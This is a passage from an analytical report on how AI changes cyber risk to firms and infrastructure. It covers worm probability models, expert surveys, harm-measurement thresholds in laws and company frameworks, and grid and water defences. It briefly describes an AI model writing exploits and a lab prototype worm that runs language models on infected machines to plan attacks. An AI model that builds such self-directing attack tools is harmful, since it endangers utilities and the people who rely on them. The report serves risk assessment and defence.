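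Raising only the OC2 figure from 0.1 to 25 per cent has a modest effect. That level's chance of an attack becomes 0.25 × 0.08 × 0.85, or 1.7 per cent, and the total rises to 5.8 per cent. But AI that helped lone hackers this much would also help larger teams. If every group from OC3 up were certain to be able to write elite exploits, the total would be 9.7 per cent. The extra expected loss would be between $0.5 billion and $8 billion a year, depending on the damage per worm, which is close to the paper's estimate of $1 billion to $10 billion.

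The column for "the rest" matters just as much. Halstead and Righetti point out that an AI model good enough at coding to write elite exploits could probably also help with the rest of the worm. If that help raised the OC2 figure from 8 to 50 per cent, the total chance would be about 18 per cent a year, and more than half of the risk would come from lone professionals.

A more basic weakness is that the model leaves out the number of willing hackers. An 85 per cent chance of at least one willing hacker could mean that there are two or fifty. Suppose that AI enables 2 per cent of OC2 hackers to complete the whole task (0.25 × 0.08). If two hackers are willing, the chance that at least one of them can do it is about 4 per cent. If fifty are willing, it is 64 per cent. The paper says that in retrospect it might have been better to include the number of actors as a separate parameter. The four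 to nine destructive worms from 1998 to 2005 suggest that few people were willing even when worms were much easier to write, though that list leaves out failed attempts.

### What the survey found

The Forecasting Research Institute helped run the survey, which paid participants about $700 each on average. Eight experts on cybersecurity and AI and 13 "superforecasters" (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) responded to the first wave, in July and August 2025. Four experts and 13 superforecasters responded to the second, in December 2025 and January 2026. Respondents read a 16-page summary of the research that left out the authors' own estimates.

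Both groups thought that meeting the condition would roughly triple the chance of a worm that did at least $10 billion of damage in 2026. The first row of this table is worked out from the increases that the authors report:

| | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a $10 billion worm, without uplift | About 12% | About 5% |
| Chance of a $10 billion worm, with uplift | 41% | 15% |
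| Expected damage from all worms in the year, without uplift | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| Expected damage from all worms in the year, with uplift | $67 billion | $33 billion |

With uplift, the experts' expected damage from worms alone exceeds the invented $50 billion a year used earlier for all attacks on ordinary firms. But the authors find the damage figures without uplift implausible, because worms since 2009 have cost only about $1 billion a year on average. A tiny chance of an enormous loss may explain much of the gap. The median superforecaster gave a 0.1 per cent chance of damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, which by itself adds $1 billion to $10 billion to the expected loss. The authors' own analysis suggests that even $200 billion in damage is hard to reach. The threefold rise with uplift is therefore more useful than the dollar totals.

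The experts and forecasters disagree about willingness, so they differ widely on where the danger comes from. Without uplift, the model gives about a 38 per cent chance of an attack each year using the experts' median answers, mostly from leading states. Using the forecasters' answers, it gives about 26 per cent, mostly from OC3 groups and OC4 states.

The experts' answers also seem inconsistent. Leading states can already write elite exploits, so AI should add little to the danger from them, yet the experts predicted a slightly larger rise than the forecasters did. The two sets of answers come from different waves of the survey, and one or two people can shift a median of four answers.

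Halstead and Righetti recruited experts who were easy to reach, some of whom had also commented on drafts of the report. Respondents could not discuss their answers with one another, and most forecasts about a hypothetical condition can't be checked against what actually happens. The survey is reasonable evidence that informed people take worms seriously, but it cannot show whether the risk is $3 billion or $30 billion a year.

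### Patching and AI defence

The extra-damage formula assumes that AI gives defenders no benefit, so it could overstate the danger. Getting users to install patches is still the slowest step for defenders.

Users now install patches faster than they used to. In data from 2008 to 2014, half of users took around 100 days to install a patch. In 2021, when attackers were exploiting flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email servers, owners had patched 80 per cent of the servers within ten days and more than 92 per cent within 23. Halstead and Righetti think that, for widely used software, 90 per cent of patches are now installed within two weeks to three months.

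Attackers have become faster too. Mythos wrote exploits for 18 of 21 recently disclosed flaws in the core of Windows, the first within 31 minutes of the patch's release. If a worm started spreading that day, most machines would still be unpatched. Even if only 8 per cent were unpatched weeks later, the worm would have many targets because there are so many machines.

The authors expect better AI models to raise the danger for about two weeks to three months after each release. After 6 to 12 months, software that developers have checked with AI starts to replace older products, and the net effect becomes unclear.

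A first major worm could also prompt better security. After the early attacks, Microsoft introduced regular patches and changed the update settings in Windows XP, and the share of users with up-to-date systems rose from 5 to 90 per cent. But a successful worm could inspire copycats, so the model covers only the first major worm.

AI could reduce the danger from worms even while making them easier to build. If only leading states gained the ability to find more flaws, and they didn't want to release worms, defenders' patches might lower the danger more than the new ability raised it. The danger grows most if less cautious people gain the ability before defenders install the patches.

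### Whether AI has reached the threshold

Survey respondents thought Elite Exploit Uplift was years away. The median expert forecast it for 2031 and the median superforecaster for 2029, according to the report's summary, though a later chapter gives 2032 and 2030. Anthropic announced Mythos about three months after the survey ended. Given a set of flaws in Firefox, Mythos produced 181 working exploits, whereas the earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 had produced two in several hundred attempts. Halstead and Righetti now say that the forecasts look conservative.

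They nevertheless judged in mid-2026 that AI had not yet met the condition, because no version of Mythos without strong safeguards was publicly available. Also, none of the exploits Anthropic described had every feature of an elite exploit. The closest took full control of a remote machine with no action by its user, but worked only on FreeBSD, an operating system that runs on too few computers to qualify. They could not rule out that an unrestricted, open-weight model as good as Mythos would meet the condition.

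Closed models have improved since then, and the best, such as GPT-6 Astra, may have most of the necessary skill. But there is no public evidence that a quarter of moderately skilled hackers could use an unrestricted model to write elite exploits, and open-weight models were still much weaker at writing them in July. If open-weight models stay only four to seven months behind closed ones, they could meet the condition in 2027, far sooner than the survey's respondents expected.

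### Worms that choose their own methods

Halstead and Righetti warn that a very damaging worm may not require elite exploits. It might instead use several weaker ones, or change its methods after release. They leave these possibilities for future research, so their estimates do not cover every way AI could bring worms back.

In June 2026, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* described a laboratory prototype of a worm that runs open-weight language models on the machines it has taken over and plans a separate attack for each new target. Patching one flaw can stop a worm like WannaCry, but this one can look for another way in. The researchers kept it in an isolated virtual environment, according to Scientific American, and told the Canadian government about the results.

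Anthropic warned in October that AI-powered worms could soon spread across smart gadgets, according to eNCA's *Why AI makes computer worms harder to stop* (2026). But Page (2026), in *'You can't patch your way out of it'*, reported that not all experts saw the prototype as a reason to panic. A language model needs far more computing power than WannaCry did, and many office computers and most gadgets could not run a capable model. An adaptive worm would probably spread more slowly than WannaCry as a result, and the extra load on infected machines might help defenders notice it.

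## How the measure of harm changes the ranking

Part of the dispute is about how to measure harm. An analyst who adds up dollars lost in an average year can rank the same attacks differently from one who counts deaths or looks at the worst year in a century. The research organisation SaferAI has used expected dollars lost per year to measure the harm from attacks on both ordinary firms and infrastructure.

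### One formula for both kinds of target

SaferAI's December 2025 study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, calculates the expected annual loss from a type of attack as

number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success.

The researchers used this formula for nine scenarios:

| Attackers | Target | Attack |
|---|---|---|
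| Amateurs (OC1) | Small and medium-sized firms | Email fraud that diverts payments |
| Individual professionals (OC2) | Organisations with sensitive data | Data theft and extortion |
| Individual professionals (OC2) | Small and medium-sized firms | Theft of passwords to sell to other criminals |
| Criminal groups (OC3) | Banks, retailers and telecoms firms | Flooding online services with traffic |
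| Criminal groups (OC3) | Firms with revenue of $10 million to $50 million | Ransomware |
| Criminal groups (OC3) | Firms with revenue of $250 million to $1 billion | Ransomware |
| States (OC4) | Regional electricity utility | Sabotage |
| States (OC4) | Electricity utility that serves several states | Sabotage |
| Leading states (OC5) | Maker of weapons and aircraft | Espionage |

For ransomware against small firms, the baseline (a world in which AI gives attackers no real help) has ten criminal groups that each make 200 attempts a year. An attempt succeeds only if the attackers complete every step, from getting in to locking the data. With the study's baseline probabilities for the five hardest steps, the chance is

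0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.65 × 0.8 ≈ 0.11.

That gives about 220 successful attacks a year. If 30 per cent of the victims pay the $100,000 that such groups hope for, the criminals earn about $6.6 million. The victims lose more, because they also pay for repairs.

The researchers thought there could be between 1 and 40 such groups, each making 75 to 500 attempts a year, so the yearly total could be anywhere from 75 to 20,000.

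The scenario also covers only a small part of ransomware. The researchers started with about 700 affiliates, criminals who rent their ransomware from a larger gang. They narrowed these to ten by counting only groups of about ten people that attack firms of this size, both steal and lock data, and get in through flawed software. Ransomware could therefore be a large problem even if the dollar total for this scenario is small, and nobody can rank the two kinds of target by comparing the totals for one ransomware scenario and one power-grid scenario.

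To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers asked nine cybersecurity experts how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve particular test problems. The experts gave a best guess and a plausible range, discussed their answers, and revised them. The process took so much of their time that they covered only ransomware against small firms. For the other scenarios, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five invented specialists, and a human expert checked for implausible answers.

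The researchers combined the answers by Monte Carlo sampling. A computer picks one expert, draws a random value for each factor from that expert's range, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. This produces a spread of possible losses instead of one figure.

In the one scenario that both human and simulated experts assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average. But their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower, and the rise in total losses they expected was sometimes less than a tenth of what the human experts expected. The infrastructure results come only from simulated experts, so they may be too low as well.

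### Small targets and large ones

The study compares small and large targets of both kinds:

| Scenario | Expected loss with late-2025 AI | Number of attackers as AI improves | Successful attacks as AI improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware, small firms | Rises | Rises | Large rise |
| Ransomware, large firms | Falls | Little change | Modest rise |
| Sabotage, small infrastructure | Rises | Falls behind the number attacking large infrastructure | Larger rise than for large infrastructure |
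| Sabotage, large infrastructure | Rises | Grows relative to the number attacking small infrastructure | Smaller rise than for small infrastructure |

Successful attacks increase more against smaller targets than larger ones, for both firms and utilities. A target's size and defences may therefore affect how much AI contributes as much as whether the target is infrastructure. This fits Murphy and Stone's concern about organisations with weak security.

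Expected losses were lower with late-2025 AI than without AI in two of the nine scenarios, ransomware against large firms and espionage by leading states. The simulated experts' explanation was that the AI tools of the time would slow down or mislead already skilled attackers. But the drop was partly an artefact of the method, because the simulated experts' ranges were often narrower than the baseline's, which removed some of the very high values and lowered the average.

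These two results are also out of date. The study based its late-2025 level partly on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which solved 55 per cent of the problems it attempted in a hacking test called Cybench. The other level, a model that can solve the hardest problems in both of the study's tests, is probably a better guide to the models of December 2026. Expected losses were higher at that level than at the late-2025 level.

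The study reports uplift as a multiple of the baseline, and email fraud by amateurs had the largest multiple with late-2025 AI. Ranking crimes by the dollar losses AI adds can give a different order. Suppose AI triples annual losses from one crime, from $1 billion to $3 billion, and raises losses from another by a fifth, from $20 billion to $24 billion. The first has a much larger multiple, but AI has added twice as many dollars to the second.

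The researchers warn against using their exact numbers to make decisions. They consider the results more useful for comparing risks and seeing whether those risks are rising or falling. They also leave any improvement in defences out of their models and assume that attackers can use AI without safeguards.

### What 272 experts expected

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used a broader measure of harm in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer a survey in several rounds, see one another's anonymous answers and reasons, and can revise their own answers. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts considered 24 risks from AI.

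The experts who rated "weapons & cyberattacks", one of the 24 categories, gave it a 21 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if governments and companies carried on as they were. They put the chance at 12 per cent with practical and affordable precautions. When all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, 27 per cent included this category, more than chose any other.

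"Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses. The category covered biological, chemical and autonomous weapons as well as hacking, so the 21 per cent is not an estimate for cyberattacks alone. The experts may also have been more worried than average, because they had volunteered for a study of AI risk and rated only the subjects they knew.

The study can't show which targets will suffer most because it put utilities in the same sector as shops and transport, and hospitals in the same sector as social services. But the experts considered national security extremely vulnerable to weapons and cyberattacks, which gives some support to concerns about attacks on governments.

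Saeri and colleagues originally set the financial threshold for a catastrophe at $10 billion. They raised it to $100 billion after a trial run, partly because some risks already did more than $10 billion of damage a year. They cited a GovAI study of the cost of cybercrime for the annual damage figure. The higher threshold makes it harder for ordinary cybercrime to qualify as a catastrophe.

Whether small attacks can still add up to a catastrophe depends on how an expert read the question, which asked about harm over five years. One expert, commenting on discrimination by AI, seems to have added up the losses over that period, because they referred to $2 billion and $20 billion a year, a fifth of the old and new thresholds. On that reading, small attacks that steadily caused $20 billion in losses a year would be a catastrophe. An expert who considered only single events would not count those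 losses as a catastrophe, even if they were certain to occur.

### Average losses and rare catastrophes

Suppose that AI-enabled attacks on ordinary firms are certain to cost $20 billion a year, and that an attack on infrastructure has a 1 per cent chance each year of costing $1 trillion. Both figures are invented. The larger threat depends on the measure:

| Measure | Attacks on ordinary firms | Attack on infrastructure |
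|---|---|---|
| Expected annual loss | $20 billion | $10 billion |
| Loss in a typical year | $20 billion | Nothing |
| Loss that an insurer must survive under a 1-in-200-year standard | $20 billion | $1 trillion |
| Chance of losing over $100 billion in a year | 0 per cent | 1 per cent |
| Chance of at least one such year in thirty | 0 per cent | 26 per cent |

A finance ministry that wants to reduce average losses should put ordinary firms first, while a regulator responsible for keeping insurers solvent should worry more about infrastructure.

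Accounting for risk aversion in the standard economic way has only a small effect here, although people often cite society's risk aversion to justify extra attention to catastrophes. The standard approach assumes that losing a dollar hurts more when people have less money. If $1 trillion of losses were spread evenly over the American economy, which produces about $30 trillion a year, everyone would lose about 3 per cent of a year's income. A common formula, which measures well-being by the logarithm of income, would then increase the weight of the loss by about 2 per cent. If the loss fell entirely on a region that produces $5 trillion a year, the increase would be about 12 per cent. The expected loss would then count as $11.2 billion, well below $20 billion.

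The same formula can give more weight to losses at small firms. If the $20 billion fell on uninsured owners who each lost half their income, it would count as almost $28 billion.

Uncertainty about the probability matters more. If an analyst thinks the yearly chance of the catastrophe is equally likely to be 0.1 per cent or 5 per cent, the average is 2.55 per cent and the expected loss is $25.5 billion, more than for ordinary firms. Almost all of this comes from the higher estimate. An analyst who took 0.1 per cent as the best guess and ignored the higher estimate would rank ordinary firms first.

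The estimates for ransomware against small firms show a similar effect. A few very high values pulled the human experts' average above the range containing the middle half of the results. The researchers admit that people struggle to judge rare extremes by intuition, and suggest modelling them separately. They add that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that losses will exceed a given amount.

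SaferAI's infrastructure scenarios also limit what its study can show about catastrophes. The larger scenario cuts off about a million customers, whereas GovAI's grid report covers a blackout that affected 100 million people.

Finally, the total harm from a type of attack can differ from the part that AI adds. If AI raised the losses of ordinary firms from $20 billion to $22 billion a year, and the chance of the catastrophe from 1 to 1.5 per cent, it would add $2 billion a year to the expected losses of ordinary firms and $5 billion to those from attacks on infrastructure. Ordinary firms would still have the larger total.

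### Counting deaths

SaferAI's study counts only economic harm, although the researchers accept that attacks on infrastructure can kill people. The Texas blackout of February 2021 gives some idea of how much difference counting deaths would make. The state health department attributed 246 deaths to the winter storm, and BuzzFeed News estimated about 700 by analyzing excess deaths.

American government agencies value safety measures using the "value of a statistical life", now about $13 million. They infer it from how much people will pay to slightly reduce their risk of death, or how much extra they must earn to accept a slightly higher one. At that value, 246 deaths count as $3.2 billion and 700 as $9.1 billion. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas cited estimates that the storm did $80 billion to $130 billion of economic damage, so counting deaths adds about 2 to 11 per cent.

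Deaths could make up more of the harm in a blackout caused by hackers than they did in Texas, where much of the economic damage came from the cold itself, for example through burst pipes. At about two people per customer, the Texas outages affected about nine million people. If the average outage lasted one or two days, there were between 14 and 27 deaths for every million person-days without power. At that rate, the blackout in GovAI's grid report, which leaves 100 million people without power for a week, would kill about 10,000 to 19,000 people. Those deaths would count as $125 billion to $250 billion, more than the $100 billion of economic damage.

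If the invented $1 trillion catastrophe had the same ratio of deaths to economic damage, its total cost would be $2.25 trillion to $3.5 trillion. Infrastructure would then have an expected annual loss of $22.5 billion to $35 billion, higher than that of ordinary firms.

This calculation probably exaggerates the toll. Many of the Texas victims froze, and others died on icy roads, which a blackout would not have caused. A week without power in spring would kill far fewer people, although an attacker might choose the coldest week of the year.

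Common cyberattacks also kill people. Researchers at the University of Minnesota estimated that ransomware attacks on American hospitals killed between 42 and 67 patients covered by Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, from 2016 to 2021. Valued at $13 million each, those deaths amount to about $0.1 billion a year. This is small compared with the financial losses from ransomware, and hospitals are critical infrastructure. Counting deaths therefore mostly strengthens the case for protecting infrastructure, from criminals as well as hostile states.

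### What money leaves out

Some of the harm people fear from attacks on infrastructure may never appear as a loss. If China threatened to cut off American electricity, and the United States decided not to defend Taiwan as a result, the threat would have caused no loss by SaferAI's measure. Volt Typhoon's access to American utilities may already affect what risks each government thinks it can take.

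A government could measure the harm from coercion by how much it would pay to remove the threat. But that amount would depend on how much its leaders already feared such an attack, so it would not help settle whether they fear it too much.

Loss of trust in government is also hard to price. If attackers deleted voter records, doubts about who won the election could last for years.

The Delphi study tried to include such harms by using a scale that covered ten kinds, including damage to democracy, human rights and privacy as well as deaths and financial losses. The scale had no separate category for coercion between states, which is one of the main reasons for worrying about infrastructure.

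Including other kinds of harm can also make attacks on ordinary firms look worse. The Delphi scale rates a leak of private data about more than a million people as "severe", the same level as hundreds of thousands of deaths. The Equifax breach, which exposed the records of about 147 million people, qualifies. A blackout across several cities is also "severe", while an infrastructure failure is catastrophic only if something like several countries lose power.

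Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their levels may not match across kinds of harm. A million deaths and $100 billion both count as catastrophic, which implies $100,000 per death. At $13 million per life, a million deaths would equal $13 trillion.

### Where laws and companies draw the line

Laws and company policies that define a catastrophe also have to choose a measure of harm. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of advanced AI to publish how they assess catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage to property, in a single incident. The definition covers cyberattacks that an AI model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

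The $1 billion threshold is low enough to include attacks much smaller than a national blackout. But a million separate attacks costing $50,000 each would not count, because the threshold applies to each incident. Lost sales, which made up much of the cost of the attack on Jaguar Land Rover, may not count as property damage either. The law also leaves out attacks in which a criminal uses AI but directs the attack personally, and most AI-assisted crime reported so far is of this kind.

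The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a much higher threshold. It covers severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The harm must also be sudden or irreversible, so blackouts and worms are more likely to qualify than a gradual rise in fraud. However, OpenAI's "High" level for cyber risk includes models that remove the obstacles to large-scale attacks, so the framework can still lead to precautions that protect ordinary firms.

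Past events, and one invented case, show how much the thresholds differ. The table supposes that an AI model had caused each of them without human oversight:

| Event | SB 53 | OpenAI's severe harm | Delphi study's catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaguar Land Rover, about $2.5 billion | Only if enough of the loss counts as property damage | No | No |
| NotPetya, about $10 billion | Only if enough of the loss counts as property damage | No | No |
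| Texas blackout, 246 deaths and $80 billion to $130 billion | Yes | No | Possibly, because of the financial loss |
| A million small attacks a year, $50 billion in total | No | No | Only if experts add up the losses |

The 2025 policies of Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic do not give a dollar figure. The test in Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised that September, is whether a model gives enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". Expected harm is an average, so the wording could cover many moderately large attacks as well as one disaster.

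Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 was unusually favourable to the economic view. Its three cyber outcomes, none specifically about power or water, were automated break-ins into well-protected company networks, automated exploitation of zero-days in popular software, and widespread economic damage from scams.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025 had formal thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for AI that automates AI research. It had none for cyberattacks, though Anthropic said it would keep studying them. A company can take precautions without a formal threshold. In 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Mythos because of the model's hacking abilities.

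Governments have sometimes openly given more weight to attacks on infrastructure. The US Department of Homeland Security's 2011 Strategic National Risk Assessment treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion, but for a cyberattack with physical effects, $100 million or a single death was enough. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, also use the assessment's economic threshold to distinguish minor incidents in which people lose control of an AI system from more serious ones.

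Neither SB 53 nor OpenAI's framework specifies how likely a catastrophe must be before it matters. American aviation regulators, by contrast, require failures that would prevent a safe landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) cites this rule and recommends stating AI risks in a similar way, for example as the probability that cyberattacks will cause more than a given amount of damage in a year.

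A rule of that kind could address both sides' concerns. For example, it might require precautions if a model added more than $1 billion a year to expected losses from ordinary attacks, or more than 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a $100 billion attack. The second limit equals $100 million a year in expected losses, so the rule would give a dollar lost in a catastrophe ten times the weight of a dollar lost in ordinary attacks.

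## Defences for infrastructure and government systems

A government that prioritised this threat would try to keep attackers away from the computers that control equipment, and to shorten outages when some attackers got through. Many measures for keeping attackers out are cheap, but protection against a very long blackout can cost billions of dollars, so whether it is worthwhile depends heavily on how likely such a blackout is.

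### Keeping attackers away from the controls

The simplest step is to take control equipment off the open internet. Utilities often leave pump controllers reachable online so that operators can adjust them from home, but anyone who scans the internet can then find them. Operators can still work from home by logging in through a gateway that requires a second proof of identity, with the controllers set to reject all other connections. This change alone might have stopped much of the campaign against American water systems in the summer of 2026. It prevents an AI model from reaching a controller directly to exploit a flaw, though the model may still look for one in the gateway.

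Replacing a factory-default password takes minutes, but someone has to know that the device exists and that changing its password won't lock out another machine that relies on it.

Separating OT from the office network takes more work. Engineers put a firewall between the two that lets through only the kinds of message the plant needs. The strictest version is a one-way link, which lets readings out and nothing in. Separation can also help a service keep running during an attack on its offices. If Colonial Pipeline had known in 2021 that the attackers had not crossed into OT, it would have had less reason to shut down. But office staff want live data from the plant and contractors want remote access, so companies tend to add new connections over the years.

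Separation is especially important because OT is hard to patch. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that unexpected traffic can disrupt these systems. Even a defender's scan for flaws could therefore cause an outage. Utilities usually wait for planned maintenance to install a patch. Until then, they can keep commands that would exploit the flaw from reaching the device.

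### Working by hand and keeping spares

Manual operation limited the damage in Ukraine and in several American towns. It requires switches and valves that people can move by hand, written instructions, and enough staff who have practised. Utilities often cut these staff when they automate. A utility that runs 20 substations from one control room would need 120 people to keep two at each substation around the clock, in three shifts. Most utilities could staff only their most important sites this way.

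Government offices need a similar fallback. Costa Rica's officials processed customs on paper after the 2022 ransomware attack but had to work out how during the crisis. An election office can print its voter rolls shortly before polling day, which would prevent much of the damage from the attack on voter records that Dubber and Lazar imagine. Tax and health agencies hold too much data to print, so they need backups that an intruder on their network can't reach.

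A utility can also keep a spare controller and an offline copy of its settings, so that it can replace a sabotaged controller within hours. Large transformers are much harder to replace because manufacturers build most of them to order. In Johns Hopkins APL's study of grid defence, Paul Stockton, a former Pentagon official, describes an American scheme for sharing spare transformers between power companies. But only special railcars can carry the heaviest transformers, and a blackout could stop the trains.

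At an assumed price of $10 million each, a hundred spares would cost $1 billion. They would also help after storms, fires and physical attacks, so the risk of hacking need not justify the whole cost.

### Restarting a dead grid

Engineers usually end a blackout by bringing in power from neighbouring areas that still have it, as they did in 2003. The American grid consists of three large networks, covering the east, the west and most of Texas. If one of them failed completely, engineers could bring in little power from outside and would need a "black start". They would start a small generator that needs no outside electricity, often a hydroelectric plant or a diesel engine, and use it to start a larger power station. They would then reconnect customers in blocks, matching each block to new supply, and join the restored areas together. A mismatch could shut an area down again and force them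 to start over.

Nobody has had to do this in the continental United States. After the Texas grid came close to total failure in 2021, its chief executive estimated that a black start could have taken weeks. Stockton expects the two bigger networks to take longer still. The blackout in Spain and Portugal in April 2025 suggests that these estimates may be too pessimistic for an undamaged grid. Engineers there restored almost all supply by the next morning, although several attempts to join separate areas failed. However, they could import power from France and Morocco and were not under attack.

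Exercises can reveal some problems before an attack. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets the grid's security rules, runs one called GridEx every two years. Utilities and officials work through simulated cyber and physical attacks and find out, for example, how they would communicate if the phones failed. They don't switch off the real grid, so GridEx can't show whether a black start would work. The Department of Energy lets utilities practise on test equipment in an exercise called Liberty Eclipse, but at a far smaller scale.

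### Splitting the grid on purpose

Stockton proposes "strategic power islanding" to prevent a cascading failure from blacking out a whole network. If one threatened, operators would disconnect the lines between regions and divide the grid into large islands, each running on its own power stations. The violent swings in voltage and frequency that spread a cascade could then no longer cross between regions. Islanding would not stop malicious software from spreading, because it travels over computer networks.

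Grids already break apart during a cascade, but not along planned borders. Most of the islands that formed in the 2003 blackout collapsed within minutes because their supply didn't match demand. Two survived by luck, one in New England and eastern Canada and the other in western New York. Stockton would draw the borders in advance around the areas run by existing "balancing authorities", the 64 organisations that match supply with demand. He would merge the small areas, and his sketch has 13 islands, with part of the Mountain West undecided.

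Grid operators expressed strong reservations about splitting the grid into separate islands, because connected regions can help each other. During a blackout in 1965, operators on Long Island cut their system off to save it. It failed anyway, and New York City lost the power that Long Island had been sending. California imports so much electricity that its island would have to leave many customers without power. New England depends on gas for half its electricity and has few pipelines, so an attack on the pipelines could bring down its island.

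Deciding when to split the grid may be the hardest part. Equipment could do it automatically when readings became dangerous, but cascades can cross several states in seconds, and attackers might falsify the readings. A cascade is also difficult to distinguish from a disturbance that operators could contain. Alternatively, the president could declare a grid security emergency when an attack was imminent, and the energy secretary could order the split. An enemy might then fake an attack to provoke a split, or strike without warning. Stockton favours orders that become stronger as the danger grows, with automatic splitting as a fallback.

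He gives no total cost. The islands would use existing power stations, so the direct spending would go mainly on modelling, planning and training. Customers who lost power would bear a much larger cost. If a split cut off 10 million people for three days, that cost would be about $4.3 billion, at the $143 per person-day implied by GovAI's grid report. A split that was certain to prevent a $100 billion blackout would then be worthwhile if the chance of that blackout was above 4.3 per cent. If the islands stayed stable only half the time, the threshold would be 8.6 per cent.

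Utilities also fear lawsuits. Californian customers sought $2.5 billion from Pacific Gas & Electric after it cut their power in 2019 to prevent wildfires. The courts rejected the claim, but industry staff told Stockton they would need legal protection before they considered islanding.

Microgrids, which are small local grids with their own generators, avoid most of these problems but cost more, averaging $2.1 million to $4 million per megawatt depending on the type. Planners estimated that one for two or three square miles of central Cleveland would cost $100 million, and it was never built. Microgrids therefore make more sense for a hospital or a military base than for a whole region.

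### Securing the batteries in Texas

The security company Centrii estimates that raising all the batteries on the Texas grid to Security Level 2 of IEC 62443, an international standard for industrial equipment, would cost $0.8 billion to $2.8 billion, according to Batteries International's *Latest analysis warns on BESS cyber security as ‘billion-dollar-blackouts’ loom* (2026). That is roughly $29,000 to $100,000 for each battery unit, based on Centrii's figure of about 28,000 units. Centrii put the damage from an attack on these batteries at $12 billion to $65 billion.

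Whether the upgrade is worth its cost depends on how likely an attack is. After 10,000 simulations, Centrii, which has a commercial interest in the answer, put the chance of a major attack on battery systems by 2031 at 92 per cent, or about 40 per cent a year. Running a simulation many times doesn't make its assumptions more accurate, and no such attack has yet caused a blackout. The 92 per cent is also not specific to Texas. If the chance there is much lower, the upgrade looks less attractive:

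| Chance of an attack on the Texas batteries | Over five years | Expected loss without the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| About 40 per cent a year | 92 per cent | $11 billion to $60 billion |
| 1 per cent a year | 4.9 per cent | $0.6 billion to $3.2 billion |
| 0.1 per cent a year | 0.5 per cent | $0.06 billion to $0.3 billion |

At 1 per cent a year, the upgrade might not pay for itself in five years even if it stopped every attack. It probably wouldn't stop every attack, because the standard defines Level 2 as protection against attackers with simple means, few resources and generic skills. A state that could take over 1,500 batteries at once would have much more than that. But the protection should last longer than five years and would also stop smaller attacks.

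Centrii's claim that taking over 5.4 per cent of the batteries could destabilise the Texas grid is more plausible when the grid is already under strain. The grid keeps enough reserve to survive the sudden loss of its two largest generators, about 2.8 gigawatts. If all the batteries could deliver 20 gigawatts, 5.4 per cent of them could deliver about 1.1. Switching those from full output to full charging would be like losing 2.2 gigawatts of supply, which the reserve should cover. An attacker could do more harm by repeating the switch or by waiting until the grid was short of power.

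Centrii estimates that an attack cutting off power to all 67 million people in Britain would cost only £2 billion to £10 billion. At $143 per person per day, that implies a blackout of between seven hours and a day and a half, while the Texas losses imply 3 to 15 days. The loss estimates may therefore depend heavily on how quickly Centrii expects engineers to restore power.

A cheaper upgrade limited to the largest batteries, or to the software that controls many of them together, might give better value.

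### What governments and companies did in 2026

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that set up a central channel for infrastructure operators, AI companies and the government to deal with flaws before attackers exploit them. It also directed federal agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools, according to S&P Global (2026). In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that uses models such as Mythos to tell defenders which flaws to fix first. This should help large companies most, because a small utility may not have anyone to act on the advice.

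In late August the government declared a national emergency to protect batteries and the wider power system from what Batteries International called "Trojan horse-style attacks", in which an enemy uses access hidden in equipment that utilities have already bought. In one survey Stockton cites, more than 85 per cent of utilities use inverters (devices that connect solar panels and batteries to the grid) from companies with ties to the Chinese government and military. Restricting new purchases would not affect the inverters already in use, and replacing them all would take years.

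Other programmes offer utilities direct help:

| Programme | Help offered | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Project Watershed 250, from 31 August | Security assessments, help with repairs, AI tools | Participating water utilities in Texas, for six months |
| Water Watch Center, from August | Intrusion monitoring and advice | Rural water utilities in 26 states |
| Anthropic's Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, from 8 October | AI models, on-site engineers, research on attackers | Defenders of OT, working with 11 partner companies |
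| Community Cyber Resilience Foundation, from 20 October | Monitoring tools, installation, training | Up to 500 water, electricity and gas utilities |

The White House had been planning Project Watershed 250 for months before the summer's attacks, according to Sabin's *Trump administration tests cyber and AI tools to secure Texas water systems* (2026). Thirteen companies provide the project's services, and officials may extend it to other states. Texas has more than 7,400 public water systems, but Texas Cyber Command's *Texas to Lead Project Watershed 250 Cybersecurity Pilot* (2026) does not give a budget or the number of systems that would take part.

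Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that its earlier work with large companies had uncovered many flaws but had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. Finding more flaws does little for a water company that can't patch the ones it already knows about. On-site engineers could help more, for instance by separating its networks. *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a warning that such systems are "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix".

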